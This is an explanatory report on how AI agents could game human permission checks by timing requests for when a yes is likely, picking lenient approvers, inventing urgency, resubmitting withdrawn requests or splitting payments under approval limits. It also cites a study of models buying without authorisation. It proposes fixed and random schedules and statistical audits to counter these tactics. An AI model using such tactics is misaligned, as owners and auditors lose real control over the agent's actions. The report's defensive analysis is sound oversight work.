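# Safeguards against strategic request timing: fixed schedules, third-party askers and disclosed predictions

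## How an AI can gain by choosing when to ask

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, such as booking a trip, buying supplies or changing a website's code. Agents do some things freely but may need a person's permission for others, such as paying a bill, deleting files or sharing personal data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how policymakers, developers and the companies that deploy agents have converged on this kind of human oversight as a main safeguard.

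The safeguard works as intended only if the AI does not choose when to ask. A person may answer the same request differently depending on mood, workload and what else happened that day. An AI that can estimate the answer can wait to ask for permission until it predicts a yes, or ask only people it predicts will say yes. This is *selective asking*. The *forecast* is the AI's estimate of the probability that a person would say yes if asked now. *Assent* is the yes itself, whether or not the person gave it freely or with good information.

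### The good-day example

Suppose an agent keeps a small firm's accounts and needs the owner's permission to move them to a new payment service. Three days in ten are good days, when the owner says yes to such a request with probability 0.8. On the other seven, the probability is 0.3. The plan and the wording of the request are the same every day.

If the agent asks on a random day, the chance of a yes is

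0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45.

If the agent can recognise a good day and waits for one, the chance is 0.80. The wait is usually short. If each day independently has a 30% chance of being good, the probability of a week without a good day is 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

A real agent would make mistakes. Say it classifies days of either kind correctly 80% of the time. It then marks as good 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of all days rightly and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 wrongly, or 0.38 in total. Of the days it marks, 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, really are good. The chance of a yes on a marked day is therefore

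0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.62.

An agent that identifies good days with 80% accuracy gets about half of the possible gain, because other days outnumber good ones and false alarms make up a sizeable share of the days it picks. At 60% accuracy it gets a yes about 50% of the time, and at 90% about 70%. An agent that tosses a coin gets a yes 45% of the time, the same as with no selection.

In these cases, the agent's choice of timing reduces the owner's power to stop the plan. The owner refuses 55% of randomly timed requests and 20% of perfectly timed ones, even though the agent makes no argument, hides no facts about the plan and doesn't change the owner's attitude to it. An agent that may ask any one of ten managers, three of them lenient, gains just as much by picking a lenient manager as it would by picking a good day.

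An agent that aims only to get approval can gain by asking when its owner is tired or rushed. A rested owner with time to spare may read the request properly, but one who is late for a train may approve whatever is asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent changes with practical factors such as time and fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, the fall in attention that comes from answering many requests.

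### What an AI may do when it predicts a no

An agent that expects a refusal can drop the plan, wait for a better day, ask someone else, or find a route that needs no permission. The table covers 100 plans that come up on random days. It assumes that the agent recognises good days without error, that a colleague who says yes with probability 0.8 is always available, and that such a route always exists.

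| On the 70 days when a no is likely, the agent | Requests on record | Yeses on record | Plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks anyway | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| drops the plan | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| waits for a good day | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| asks the lenient colleague | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| takes a route that needs no permission | 30 | 24 | 94 |

Dropping the plan is the mildest of these. Nothing happens without the owner's approval, and fewer plans go ahead than if the agent had asked every time. But the agent's forecast replaces the owner's decision on 70 plans, 21 of which the owner would have approved, and the owner never learns what the agent keeps planning to do.

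When the agent waits for a favorable day to ask, the owner keeps formal control because they still decide on every plan, but the agent chooses the day of each decision. The record then makes the owner look much more supportive of these plans than a random sample of days would. An agent that can ask again after a refusal gains even more.

An AI can also gain by choosing whom to ask, much as a child takes a request to the more lenient parent. The person who would normally decide loses any say and may not hear of the request, while the record contains a valid approval from someone else. Readers of the record can notice the switch only if they know who would normally have decided.

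An agent might avoid needing permission by, for example, splitting a payment into sums below the approval limit. Using such routes for those 70 plans removes all of the owner's control over them, yet leaves the same record of 30 requests and 24 approvals as dropping them would. An auditor can tell an agent that bypasses approval from one that drops the plans only by checking a log of actions alongside the log of approvals. By the same logic, an agent that is sure of the answer has little reason to ask at all.

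Some evidence suggests that current models lean towards acting without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models shopping and hotel-booking tasks and compared their choices with those of fifteen human annotators, who marked how much they would let an agent do without asking. Where an annotator had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway in 39% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. They asked for confirmation in about 4% of cases, while the annotators wanted it in about half. The instructions did tell the models that the user disliked interruptions, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the models avoided asking because they predicted a refusal. It shows only how readily they act without asking when they can. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when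 an agent changes its plan, which is when it would begin to avoid asking.

### Choosing the moment and changing the mind

Selective asking leaves the person's dispositions unchanged and only determines the day of the request. *Prior influence* is anything the AI does before the request that makes a yes more likely. In the example, selective asking doesn't change the chance of a yes on a good day (0.8) or on any other day (0.3), or the share of days that are good (three in ten). Prior influence changes these numbers. If the AI arranged the owner's calendar so that six days in ten were good, a request on a random day would get a yes 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). A rule that stops the AI from choosing when to ask would remove the gain from selective asking but not the gain from prior influence.

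A person's answer can depend on their beliefs as well as their mood. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people which data an agent needed for a task and whether they would share it. When data was unnecessary, participants who recognised this agreed to share it about 38% of the time, while those who believed it was necessary agreed about 78% of the time. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people or the requests. Still, it suggests how much an agent could gain by making a request look necessary.

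The difference between the two can be small. An agent that waits until the supervisor is tired is selecting, but one that sends forty trivial requests in the morning to tire the supervisor before the important one is using prior influence, even though each of the forty is honest.

### How well current systems predict permission decisions

An AI system gains little from choosing when to ask if it cannot predict the answer. The most direct test of this ability is a study by Wu and colleagues, who wanted to build an assistant that would make permission decisions for users instead of constantly prompting them. They collected answers to invented scenarios from about 200 people in the United States. Their system combined a language model, which read a person's earlier decisions, with a method that drew on the decisions of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose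 to 94.4% when its confidence was high, but those cases made up only 25.9% of requests. Without any history of the person's permissions, accuracy fell to 66.9%, slightly below the 69.3% that always guessing yes would have achieved. With a history of one to four earlier queries, it was 77.7%.

For an agent that seeks a yes, the relevant measure is how often people grant the requests it makes, not the model's overall accuracy. People granted 92.8% of the requests for which the full model predicted a yes, compared with 69.3% of all requests. Even the version without any history would have raised the share to 83.0%, despite its poor accuracy. An agent can therefore gain from selective asking even with a weak forecast, provided it can forgo some requests that people would probably have granted.

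Other work confirms that strangers are hard to predict. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) applied a newer method to the same data and tested it on 51 people. The method predicted which of them would let an agent share a given item automatically, using only background facts such as age group and trust in AI. Its AUC was about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) had nine language models predict how 1,000 real users had answered questions about sharing data, again without their past decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, most of which were on four- or five-point scales. Stronger models have appeared since, but within the study neither a larger model nor more reasoning helped noticeably.

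A person's own past answers help far more. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of an annotator's own judgments let a simple statistical model predict which further purchases that person would leave to the agent, with a median accuracy of 0.79. But for the one annotator who had judged every case, a model trained on clothing purchases did badly on hotel bookings, and vice versa. An assistant that has worked for someone for months in one line of business is therefore much better able to choose when to ask than a new one.

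These figures are close to the 80% in the good-day example, but all four studies predict which requests a person will grant, and none predicts the day on which the person will grant them. Wu and colleagues also trained and tested only on firm answers ("always share" and "never share") and excluded those in which people wanted the agent to ask again next time. The excluded answers made up more than half of the total on average, and the day presumably matters most for them.

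### Has anyone seen a deployed AI do this?

As of December 2026, no known study has observed a deployed AI timing its permission requests to get a yes. This behavior would be hard to detect from ordinary logs, which record the requests an agent made but not the ones it held back.

The nearest deployed case concerns suggestions. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature that proposes a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns it reward, to teach the feature when to stay quiet. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

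0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both are relative changes over the same amount of work, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and what mostly disappeared was the rejections. Jackson and colleagues also report an earlier finding that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, skipped a suggestion when a filter scored it below 15%.

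Withholding a poor suggestion helps the programmer, and a suggestion is not a request for permission. But the same training method would also work for such requests. If the accounts agent gained 0.5 for a yes and lost 0.5 for a no, its expected reward for asking would be +0.3 on a good day and −0.2 on any other. Training would push it towards asking only on good days, without anyone intending it.

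Google's Chrome browser forecasts answers to real permission requests, though on the user's behalf. When a website asks to send notifications or to know the user's location, a model estimates whether the user will refuse. If refusal is very likely, the browser shrinks the prompt to a small label beside the address bar. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Interrupt Me*, examined more than 20 million prompts and found that users granted only about 1% of those shrunk because of the model's forecast. This figure somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy, because users don't grant prompts they overlook. Of the users surveyed, 51% had not noticed the shrunken prompt, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request. The documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the same basic design. In this design the website seeks permission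 and the browser makes the forecast, whereas an AI agent may do both.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's limited attention. It studies when each agent should ask its question and which question the person should answer next, with the aim of saving time. The same control over timing would also help an agent whose aim was to get the person to agree.

### The proposed safeguards

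A *fixed schedule* sets the times for asking in advance, and everyone knows them. A *random schedule* sets them by a chance process that the AI cannot control or predict. A *third-party asker* is a person, institution or program that makes the request on behalf of the AI seeking a yes, and is separate from it. Under an *ask-regardless rule*, the AI must ask whenever a *trigger* occurs, such as reaching a certain kind of action, whatever answer it forecasts. A *disclosed forecast* is one that the person asked, or an auditor, can see before or after the answer. The rival approach leaves the timing alone and removes what the AI gains from a yes, so that it has no reason to prefer one day to another.

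There is little direct evidence on how these safeguards work with AI systems. Most of what follows relies on analogies with governments that choose election dates, hospitals that approach families about organ donation, websites that ask for browser permissions, and the law of consent. Unlike the askers in those cases, an AI system may combine thousands of requests a day with a forecast for each, so each analogy has to be tested separately.

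## Fixed dates for asking

A fixed schedule takes the choice of day away from the AI. If the accounts agent may put requests to the owner only on Fridays, it can't act on a prediction that the owner is more likely to agree on a Tuesday. The owner doesn't need to know whether the agent makes forecasts, how accurate they are, or whether training has given it a habit of waiting. Anyone can compare the dates of the agent's requests with the calendar to check that it kept the rule. A ban on waiting for favorable moments would be much harder to enforce, because an auditor would have to establish why the agent asked when it did. Fixed dates also let the owner keep an hour free to read the requests properly.

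In the good-day example, suppose Fridays are good as often as any other day and the agent brings every plan to the owner on the next Friday. The chance of a yes is then 45%, the same as on a random day, however well the agent can read the owner's mood. In a five-day week, a plan waits two working days on average, whereas an agent holding out for a good day would wait an average of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 days. The schedule is therefore no slower than waiting for a good day, though it is slower than asking at once.

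This calculation assumes that Friday is an ordinary day, that the agent holds nothing back and that nobody grants exceptions. If any of these is false, the agent can do better than 45%. Elections provide the best evidence on how much askers gain from choosing the date, and on the effects of laws meant to stop them.

### Governments that choose election day

In many parliamentary systems, the government may call an election before its term ends. A prime minister who does so needs the voters' approval, but can use opinion polls to forecast the result and can choose the date. Schleiter and Belu, in *Electoral incumbency advantages and the introduction of fixed parliamentary terms*, describe how carefully British leaders chose it. Before the 1959 election, Harold Macmillan's party analysed every constituency and predicted a majority of thirteen if he called the election then. In 1983, Margaret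 Thatcher waited for good local election results before announcing a general election.

Choosing a favorable time to ask is easier for an AI seeking permission than for a government calling an election. A government that calls an early election gives up the rest of its term, while an AI that waits gives up only time. A government must also face the voters eventually, and other parties campaign against it. One person's answer can also vary much more from day to day than the combined answer of millions of voters. Election results can therefore indicate whether choosing the date helps the asker, but not how much an AI would gain.

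In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, Schleiter and Tavits compared 318 elections in 27 European countries between 1945 and 2013. They classed 44 as opportunistic because the government called them early to benefit from good polls, a strong record or a weak opposition. Another 186 were regular, and 88 came early because the government had failed, for example by losing a coalition partner. The prime minister's party won about 8 percentage points more of the vote in opportunistic elections than in regular ones. Prime ministers kept their jobs after 75% of opportunistic elections and 49% of regular ones.

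These differences don't prove that timing helped, since popular governments might call more early elections and would have done well on any date. Schleiter and Tavits therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a government picks its election date but is otherwise unconnected to its result. They chose the prime minister's constitutional power to dissolve parliament and scored it from 0 (Norway, where the prime minister has none) to 10 (Britain until 2011, where the prime minister had full discretion). Most of these rules date from constitutional settlements made long before the government of the day took office, so its popularity cannot explain them.

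Schleiter and Tavits first used the power score to estimate how likely each election was to be opportunistic. The score alone accounted for about 40% of the variation. They then related the government's vote share to this estimated likelihood instead of to what the government did. Popularity may influence a government's decision to call an election but not the rules the government inherited, so this step removes most of the distortion. The estimated bonus was 11 points without other adjustments and about 5 points after they allowed for the decade, the party's previous vote share, economic growth and inflation.

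The estimate depends on the assumption that dissolution rules affect votes only through the timing of elections. Schleiter and Tavits acknowledge that no data can confirm this, but two checks support it. Differences between party systems did not explain the result, and the rules had no further effect on votes once the analysis accounted for which elections were opportunistic. The size of the bonus is less certain than its direction, since it was only 2 to 2.25 points in Western Europe alone.

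### Would the same governments have won anyway?

Schleiter and Belu looked more closely at Britain, where they counted ten of 17 post-war elections as timed for advantage. In those ten, the prime minister's party won 5.9 points more of the vote and 11.6 points more of the seats than in the other seven. After they adjusted for the party's previous result, economic growth and unemployment, the differences were about 3.5 and 11 points. With only 17 elections, the vote figure is imprecise (standard error 1.9 points), but a few points matter in Britain, where the winning margin was less than 4 points in eight of those elections.

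Schleiter and Belu also used polls to assess how the same governments would have done on other dates. Eight of the ten had trailed the main opposition party at other times in the same term. Harold Wilson's Labour government, for instance, took office in March 1974 without a majority and suffered 20 defeats in parliament. Its poll lead reached ten points but was already starting to slip when Wilson called an election for October. Labour won a narrow majority, and Schleiter and Belu judge that it would probably have lost a later election.

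Mid-term polls are an imperfect guide to the regular election, since a government that trails in them may recover by then. But they do show that voters' support for the same government changed a good deal within one term.

The political scientist Alastair Smith doubts that choosing the date gives governments much advantage. He argues that leaders call early elections because they expect trouble ahead, and that voters infer this and lower their opinion of the government. Some also resent the manoeuvre. Schleiter and Belu reply that voters can infer this only if an early election surprises them, and nine of the ten British elections were not surprises. Newspapers had speculated about them, the term was running out, or the government's majority was obviously too small. The exception was 1970, when Wilson called an election days after a poll put Labour 7.5 points ahead, and lost. That case fits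 Smith's argument, but on average any penalty from voters was smaller than the gain from good timing.

An AI's request would rarely send this kind of signal. Voters can recognise an early election because they know when the next one is due. The owner of the small firm has no due date for the AI's requests, so they can't tell whether one has come early.

The record of the ten British governments counts against another objection, that only strong governments dare to call early elections and their strength explains their results. Eight had trailed in the polls, and three called elections less than two years into a parliament because they had a tiny majority or none. Schleiter and Belu add that a government confident of staying popular would have no reason to cut its term short. The European study also avoids much of the problem because it relies on differences in constitutional rules, not on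 which governments chose to call early elections.

### When the day decides who answers

A prime minister who calls an election at a good moment faces much the same electorate in a better mood. In local elections, the date can also change who votes. Berry and Gersen call this selective participation in *The Timing of Elections*. When a vote falls on an unusual day, people with little at stake stay at home, so those with a strong interest make up more of the voters. Similarly, if a firm's managers took turns approving requests, an agent that knew the rota could choose a lenient manager by choosing the day.

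School boards in the United States often need voters' approval to raise taxes or borrow money, and many have been free to choose the date of the vote. Meredith (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Direct Democracy*, found that Wisconsin boards' use of special elections was related to differences between the preferences of voters in low-turnout and high-turnout elections. This would be expected if boards chose dates when the people voting were more likely to give them the result they wanted.

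Choosing the date of a vote may affect the result less than the people who choose it believe. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, examined more than 10,000 school tax and bond measures in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, comparing measures from the same district on different kinds of election day. Turnout in special elections was below 30% in all four states, yet the electorate's political leanings changed little, with the Democratic share falling by about 4 points at most. Teachers and other school staff rarely made up more than a tenth of voters. Since the average measure won or lost by at least 8 points, shifts of this size would seldom have changed the result.

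The electorates differed more by age. People over 65 were a little over a third of voters in presidential elections, and their share was 8 to 16 percentage points higher in special elections. Measures were less likely to pass in special elections than in presidential ones, by 16 points in California, 10 in Ohio and 18 in Wisconsin, but they were 15 points more likely to pass in Texas. Kogan and colleagues suggest this is because Texas freezes school property taxes for homeowners once they reach 65, so older voters can support a new school at no cost to themselves. *Analyzing Electoral Timing and Outcomes*, a study of local sales-tax votes in Georgia, also found that special elections made approval more likely.

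Kogan and colleagues present their figures on passage as descriptive. A board may hold a special election in spring because it expects poor test results in autumn, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the date from the board's reasons for choosing it. Still, the contrast between states suggests that a low-turnout date helps only an asker who correctly predicts how those who turn out will vote. A board relying on a false rule of thumb could pick a date that lowers its chances. An AI that forecasts badly might do the same, but one with a long record of a person's answers has better evidence than a local rule of thumb.

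Since 2018, Wisconsin has let school boards ask voters to exceed the state's limit on their revenue only on regular spring or fall election days, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Referenda Information*. A board can still choose between those dates. Boards continued to ask after the change. PBS Wisconsin (2018) counted 74 school referendums already held that year and another 82 due in November.

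### How Britain's fixed terms came undone

In 2011 Britain's coalition government gave up the prime minister's power to choose election day. Under the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, elections would take place on the first Thursday in May every five years. *The intention behind the repeal of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* (Strong, 2022) describes two exceptions. An early election could take place if two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons voted for one, or if no government won the support of the Commons within 14 days of a vote of no confidence. Only the 2015 election kept to the five-year timetable.

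In April 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, asked the Commons for an early election, and it agreed by 522 votes to 13. Senedd Research's *Triggering an early election* (2017) records that Labour, the main opposition party, voted overwhelmingly in favour. The two-thirds rule allowed Labour to block the date May had picked, but an opposition party that wants to govern can hardly vote against a chance to do so. The Act did not prevent May from acting on the forecast, which proved wrong when she lost her majority.

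In 2019 the opposition refused, and Boris Johnson's government failed three times to win a two-thirds vote for an early election. It then passed a short law that set the Act aside and fixed an election for 12 December. This needed only a simple majority in the Commons, as the Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act* explains, although the House of Lords also had to pass it. Parliament repealed the Act in 2022. The Cabinet Office's *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) confirm that governments can again call an election when they choose within a five-year limit, and that courts cannot review the decision.

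The Act did constrain the prime minister. A committee of MPs, quoted in the UK Government's reply, argued that it had achieved its aim because even in 2019 the prime minister needed the consent of the Commons. Johnson could not simply announce a date and had to keep asking. But a government normally has a simple majority, and the two-thirds requirement protected the timetable only as long as nobody with such a majority wanted to remove it.

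An AI should not be able to change the schedule for its own requests or easily persuade others to change it. An agent with permission to edit the firm's settings might be able to move the Friday slot, much as Johnson's government changed the law. The schedule should therefore sit in a separate system that holds requests until the set date, and the agent should have no access to that system's settings. The person who decides on exceptions should gain nothing from approval and lose little by refusing. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's output would be a poor choice, even if the rules required their signature.

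### Urgent requests

Some requests cannot wait for the next scheduled date. A supplier may threaten to cut off deliveries, or the agent may find that someone is stealing from the account. A schedule without exceptions would do harm in such cases, and people would soon abandon it. But if the agent decides what is urgent, it can regain most of its control over when to ask.

Suppose a plan comes up on Monday morning and the agent can declare it urgent on any day before Friday. The chance that at least one of the four days is good is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the agent asks on the first good day and otherwise waits for the Friday slot, the chance of a yes is

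0.76 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.45 ≈ 0.72.

The schedule was meant to hold this at 0.45, but it would be 0.80 if the agent could choose the day freely. The owner would see an agent that follows the schedule but often makes urgent requests.

Wisconsin's exception for school referendums is much narrower. A district that has suffered a natural disaster may hold a special vote within six months of it, but no sooner than 70 days after the board's resolution. The board cannot cause a natural disaster, and anyone can check whether one has happened. The 70-day wait also makes it hard to time the vote to voters' mood. A firm could copy the idea by listing in advance the events that justify an urgent request, such as a bank's fraud alert or a court deadline, and having a separate system confirm them. Seventy days would be too long to wait for most such events, so the protection would have to come mainly from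 how the events are defined.

Even when a deadline is genuine, the agent may be partly responsible for the urgency. An agent that knows on Friday that a contract will expire the following Wednesday can leave it off that day's list and raise it on Tuesday, if that turns out to be a good time to ask. The request is urgent by then, so a better test is whether the agent could have raised it on the last set date. If it could have, the firm should treat the request as late, look into the reason and limit what the agent can gain, for example by extending the old contract for a week and leaving the new one for Friday.

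An urgent approval should cover only the step that cannot wait. For example, an agent trying to stop a theft can ask to freeze the account immediately, but should leave the choice of a new bank until Friday. If the owner doesn't answer, the agent should take the option that is easiest to reverse, which the firm should define in advance. The owner may also look at the waiting list early, because they are then choosing the time themselves. This doesn't extend to looking because the agent urged them to, since the agent would again be choosing the time.

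Records of urgent requests can reveal abuse. If urgent requests are no more attractive than others and come up on random days, the owner should approve about nine out of 20. An agent that saved them for good days would get about 16 approvals. With random timing, 16 or more would occur in fewer than two of every thousand sets of 20. A high approval rate gives an auditor grounds to check whether the events were real and when the agent first knew of them, but it does not prove misuse, because people may have good reason to approve real emergencies more often.

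### Requests that are never quite ready

An agent can follow the calendar exactly and still choose its day by deciding when a plan is ready. On a bad Friday, it might report that the figures need more work and bring the plan a week later. If it can do this once for each plan, the chance of a yes is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.555.

If it can postpone as often as it likes, the chance returns to 0.80, and the average delay is 2.3 weeks instead of 2.3 days. All recorded requests would still fall on Fridays, so nothing would be detected by the simple comparison with the calendar.

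Closing the list several days before the answer makes it harder for the agent to time its requests to the owner's mood. If the agent must submit its plans by Monday for a decision on Friday, and the owner's mood on one day doesn't predict their mood on another, it can't choose Fridays when the owner is in a good mood. It could still exploit predictable moods, such as the owner's relief after the end of the tax year. The firm would also need a log, kept outside the agent's control, of when each plan first came up, so that an auditor could find plans that missed a submission date. Unless the agent is also required to ask when the trigger occurs, it could follow a fixed schedule and never ask at all.

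The choice of day also matters. Suppose half of Fridays are good but only a quarter of other weekdays are, so that three days in ten are still good overall. Requests get a yes 55% of the time on Fridays (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) and 42.5% of the time on other days. An agent that suggests Friday "because the week's figures are complete" gains ten percentage points over the 45% for a random day from then on, without breaking any rule. Its developer could make the same choice for every customer by shipping the product with Friday as the default.

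American parties fight over election calendars for this reason. *Off-Cycle and Over-the-Hill* (2018), a summary by Kogan and colleagues of their school study, describes laws in California and Iowa that moved local elections to dates with higher turnout. Democrats passed the California law without any Republican votes. Republicans united behind the Iowa law, and 70% of Democratic legislators opposed it. Each party acted on its own forecast of who would turn out. The person who answers the requests should therefore choose the dates, preferably before seeing any suggestion from the agent. Any change to the dates should take effect later, so that it doesn't favor a particular request. Whichever dates are chosen, an AI that knows them in advance has time to influence the answer beforehand.

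### The cost of waiting

Waiting can delay an AI agent's work by more than the average of two days suggests, because one job may need several permissions in turn, each depending on the last. With one slot a week, a job with five such steps would take at least four weeks from the first answer to the last, even if the agent did its own part in minutes. It could do other work in the meantime, if it had any.

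Britain had a damaging version of this problem in 2019. Strong describes how the government could not get its business through parliament, and parliament would not agree to an election. Under the older rules, Theresa May could have called one that March. A firm can escape such a deadlock more easily, because the owner can give the agent broader standing permission and stop answering individual requests. If long waits push the owner to do this, the schedule will have reduced their control more than selective asking would have.

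Requests can also become outdated before the owner sees them. A price available on Monday may be gone by Friday, so the owner could approve an offer that no longer exists. The agent should correct such facts before the owner decides, but the original request should be kept in a separate record, because an agent allowed to rewrite its request on the day of the decision can also adapt it to the owner's mood.

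Saving up requests also brings back approval fatigue. An agent that needs ten permissions a day would present 50 on Friday. An owner who reads the first few carefully might approve the last ones with little scrutiny, and an agent that controlled the order could put the most doubtful plan near the end. Listing requests in the order they came up would remove that control but not the fatigue. Weekly or monthly dates are therefore a poor fit for routine approvals, but they suit a small number of important decisions that can wait, such as a new supplier, a higher spending limit or the renewal of a standing permission.

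More frequent slots would reduce the delay and the backlog of requests, but they would also make postponing easier. With a slot every afternoon, an agent that is allowed to call a plan unfinished can wait for a good day almost as easily as if there were no schedule. Shorter intervals therefore make the safeguard depend more on the rule that each plan must go to the owner at the next slot.

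## Random times and limits on asking again

Under a random schedule, the agent neither chooses the day of its request nor knows it in advance. The accounts agent submits its plan, and the request goes to the owner at a randomly chosen time. Because that time doesn't depend on the owner's mood, the chance of a yes in the good-day example is 45%, however well the agent forecasts. This is true even if Fridays are better than other days, so it no longer matters who picked the weekday.

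Neither a fixed nor a random schedule limits how often the agent may ask. An agent that is refused on one random date can request another date, and it can gain more this way than it would from perfect timing.

### How the draw works

The agent should be able to start the draw but not to influence it. Suppose a separate program, the scheduler, passes on all requests to the owner. The procedure could run like this:

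1. At the start of the month, an auditor picks a long secret number, gives it to the scheduler and publishes its hash. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from the number, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the number.
2. When a plan comes up, the agent submits the finished request. The scheduler records the time and locks the text.
3. The scheduler waits for the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. It combines that value with the secret number and the request's serial number, and a published formula turns the result into a time within five working days.
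4. The scheduler keeps the time to itself. The request appears on the owner's screen when the time comes, and the agent learns the time only when it gets the answer.
5. At the end of the month, the auditor publishes the secret number. Anyone with the log can check it against the hash, repeat the calculation for each request and compare the result with the time when the request reached the owner.

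The draw needs both the beacon value and the secret number. Without the secret number, the agent could use the published formula to work out the time in advance, so the agent sees that number only after every request that used it has gone out. The auditor has to commit to the number before the beacon value exists, because an auditor who wanted a particular result could otherwise try thousands of numbers and keep the most convenient one.

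The final check can prove that the scheduler followed the draw, but not that the draw stayed secret. If the agent found a way to read the scheduler's memory, it would know every date in advance, and the log would still pass the check. The agent should therefore have no access to the scheduling system, as with a fixed schedule.

An agent can also defeat random timing if it may withdraw a request and submit it again later. It can withdraw every pending request on the morning of a bad day and resubmit on the next good one. The owner would then answer only on good days, and the chance of a yes would return to 80%, even though each draw was fair. To prevent this, a withdrawn request should still reach the owner at its original time, with a note that the agent has withdrawn it, so that the owner can answer it anyway.

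A random delay with a fixed maximum becomes more predictable as the agent waits. If the scheduler picks one of five days with equal probability, starting with the day of submission, the average wait is two days. But an agent whose request hasn't gone out by the fourth evening knows it will go out on the fifth day. The scheduler could instead give each day a one-in-three chance, however long the request has already waited. The average wait is still two days, and the agent learns nothing about the remaining wait as time passes, but about 13% of requests (⅔ to the fifth power) wait five days or longer.

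### Surprise inspections and announced ones

Economists have asked a similar question about inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose product has either high or low quality. Quality changes by chance, but the firm can make high quality more likely through effort that nobody else sees. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of its product. A regulator wants the firm to make full effort all the time, and can pay to inspect the product and publish the result.

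If the regulator announces the dates, the firm has a strong incentive to work just before an inspection but little just after one. Varas and colleagues call this "window dressing". Random inspections with a constant hazard rate (the same chance of a visit at every moment) keep the incentive steady and are the cheapest way to secure effort. But some visits will fall soon after the previous one, when the regulator has little new to learn. If the regulator mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement, periodic reviews are better. Restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random, whereas airliners get one kind of routine check every 400 to 600 flight hours.

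When effort and information both matter, the best policy in the model combines fixed and random timing. The regulator leaves a recently inspected firm alone for a fixed period. It then inspects a fraction of the firms whose period has ended and moves the rest into a pool, from which it randomly picks firms to inspect at a constant rate.

This reasoning applies to prior influence more than to selective asking, which both kinds of schedule remove equally well. Suppose the agent can turn one day a week into a good day, for example by saving up pleasant news. If requests always go out on Fridays, it does this every Friday and gets a yes 80% of the time. If the day is random, its effort falls on the right day only one time in five, and the chance of a yes is

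0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.52.

However, a regulator wants the firm to make an effort every day, while the owner wants the agent not to try to influence them. A random date lowers the expected benefit of each attempt, which may discourage an agent if influencing the owner takes effort. If the agent can do it effortlessly, it has reason to do it every day, and the random date would make things worse.

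Other models also give mixed support to random timing. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball et al. (2023) study a worker on a long project whose employer dismisses anyone caught shirking. Random inspections are best if the work mainly prevents a breakdown, and periodic ones are best if it mainly brings a breakthrough closer. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that predictable inspections achieve the greatest possible compliance when the agent can report its own lapses. The agent doesn't forecast the inspector's mood in any of these models, so they can't show which schedule an owner should use.

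### A test for selective asking

Unlike fixed dates, random times also show how often the owner says yes when nobody has chosen the moment. An auditor can compare that rate with the rate for requests the agent timed itself. A firm could let the agent time most requests and use random times for the rest as a check.

The number of answers this takes depends on the size of the gap. Let p₁ be the approval rate for requests the agent timed and p₂ the rate for random ones. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed in each group is

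n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that an agent with no timing advantage would fail the test about one time in 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test would detect a real gap of the assumed size four times out of five. With approval rates of 80% and 45%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2475) / 0.1225 ≈ 26.

An agent that makes one request a week would provide 26 answers in each group within a year. Less accurate agents are much harder to catch:

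| Days the agent classifies correctly | Approval rate when it picks the day | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 26 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 80% | 62% | 138 |
| 60% | 50% | about 1,900 |

The last column uses unrounded approval rates. The agents that are hardest to catch also gain the least, but a small gain matters if the same agent works for thousands of firms. Its developer could combine the firms' records and reach 1,900 answers quickly.

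The groups don't have to be the same size. If the agent times four requests for every random one, about 18 random answers and 74 agent-timed ones give the same power. The test then needs more answers in total but interrupts the owner at random moments less often.

A gap between the groups does not prove selective asking. The agent may have used its freedom for its best plans, or for emergencies that any owner would approve. Random requests may arrive during meetings, when the owner refuses everything. The owner may also have become more trusting over the year while the share of random requests fell.

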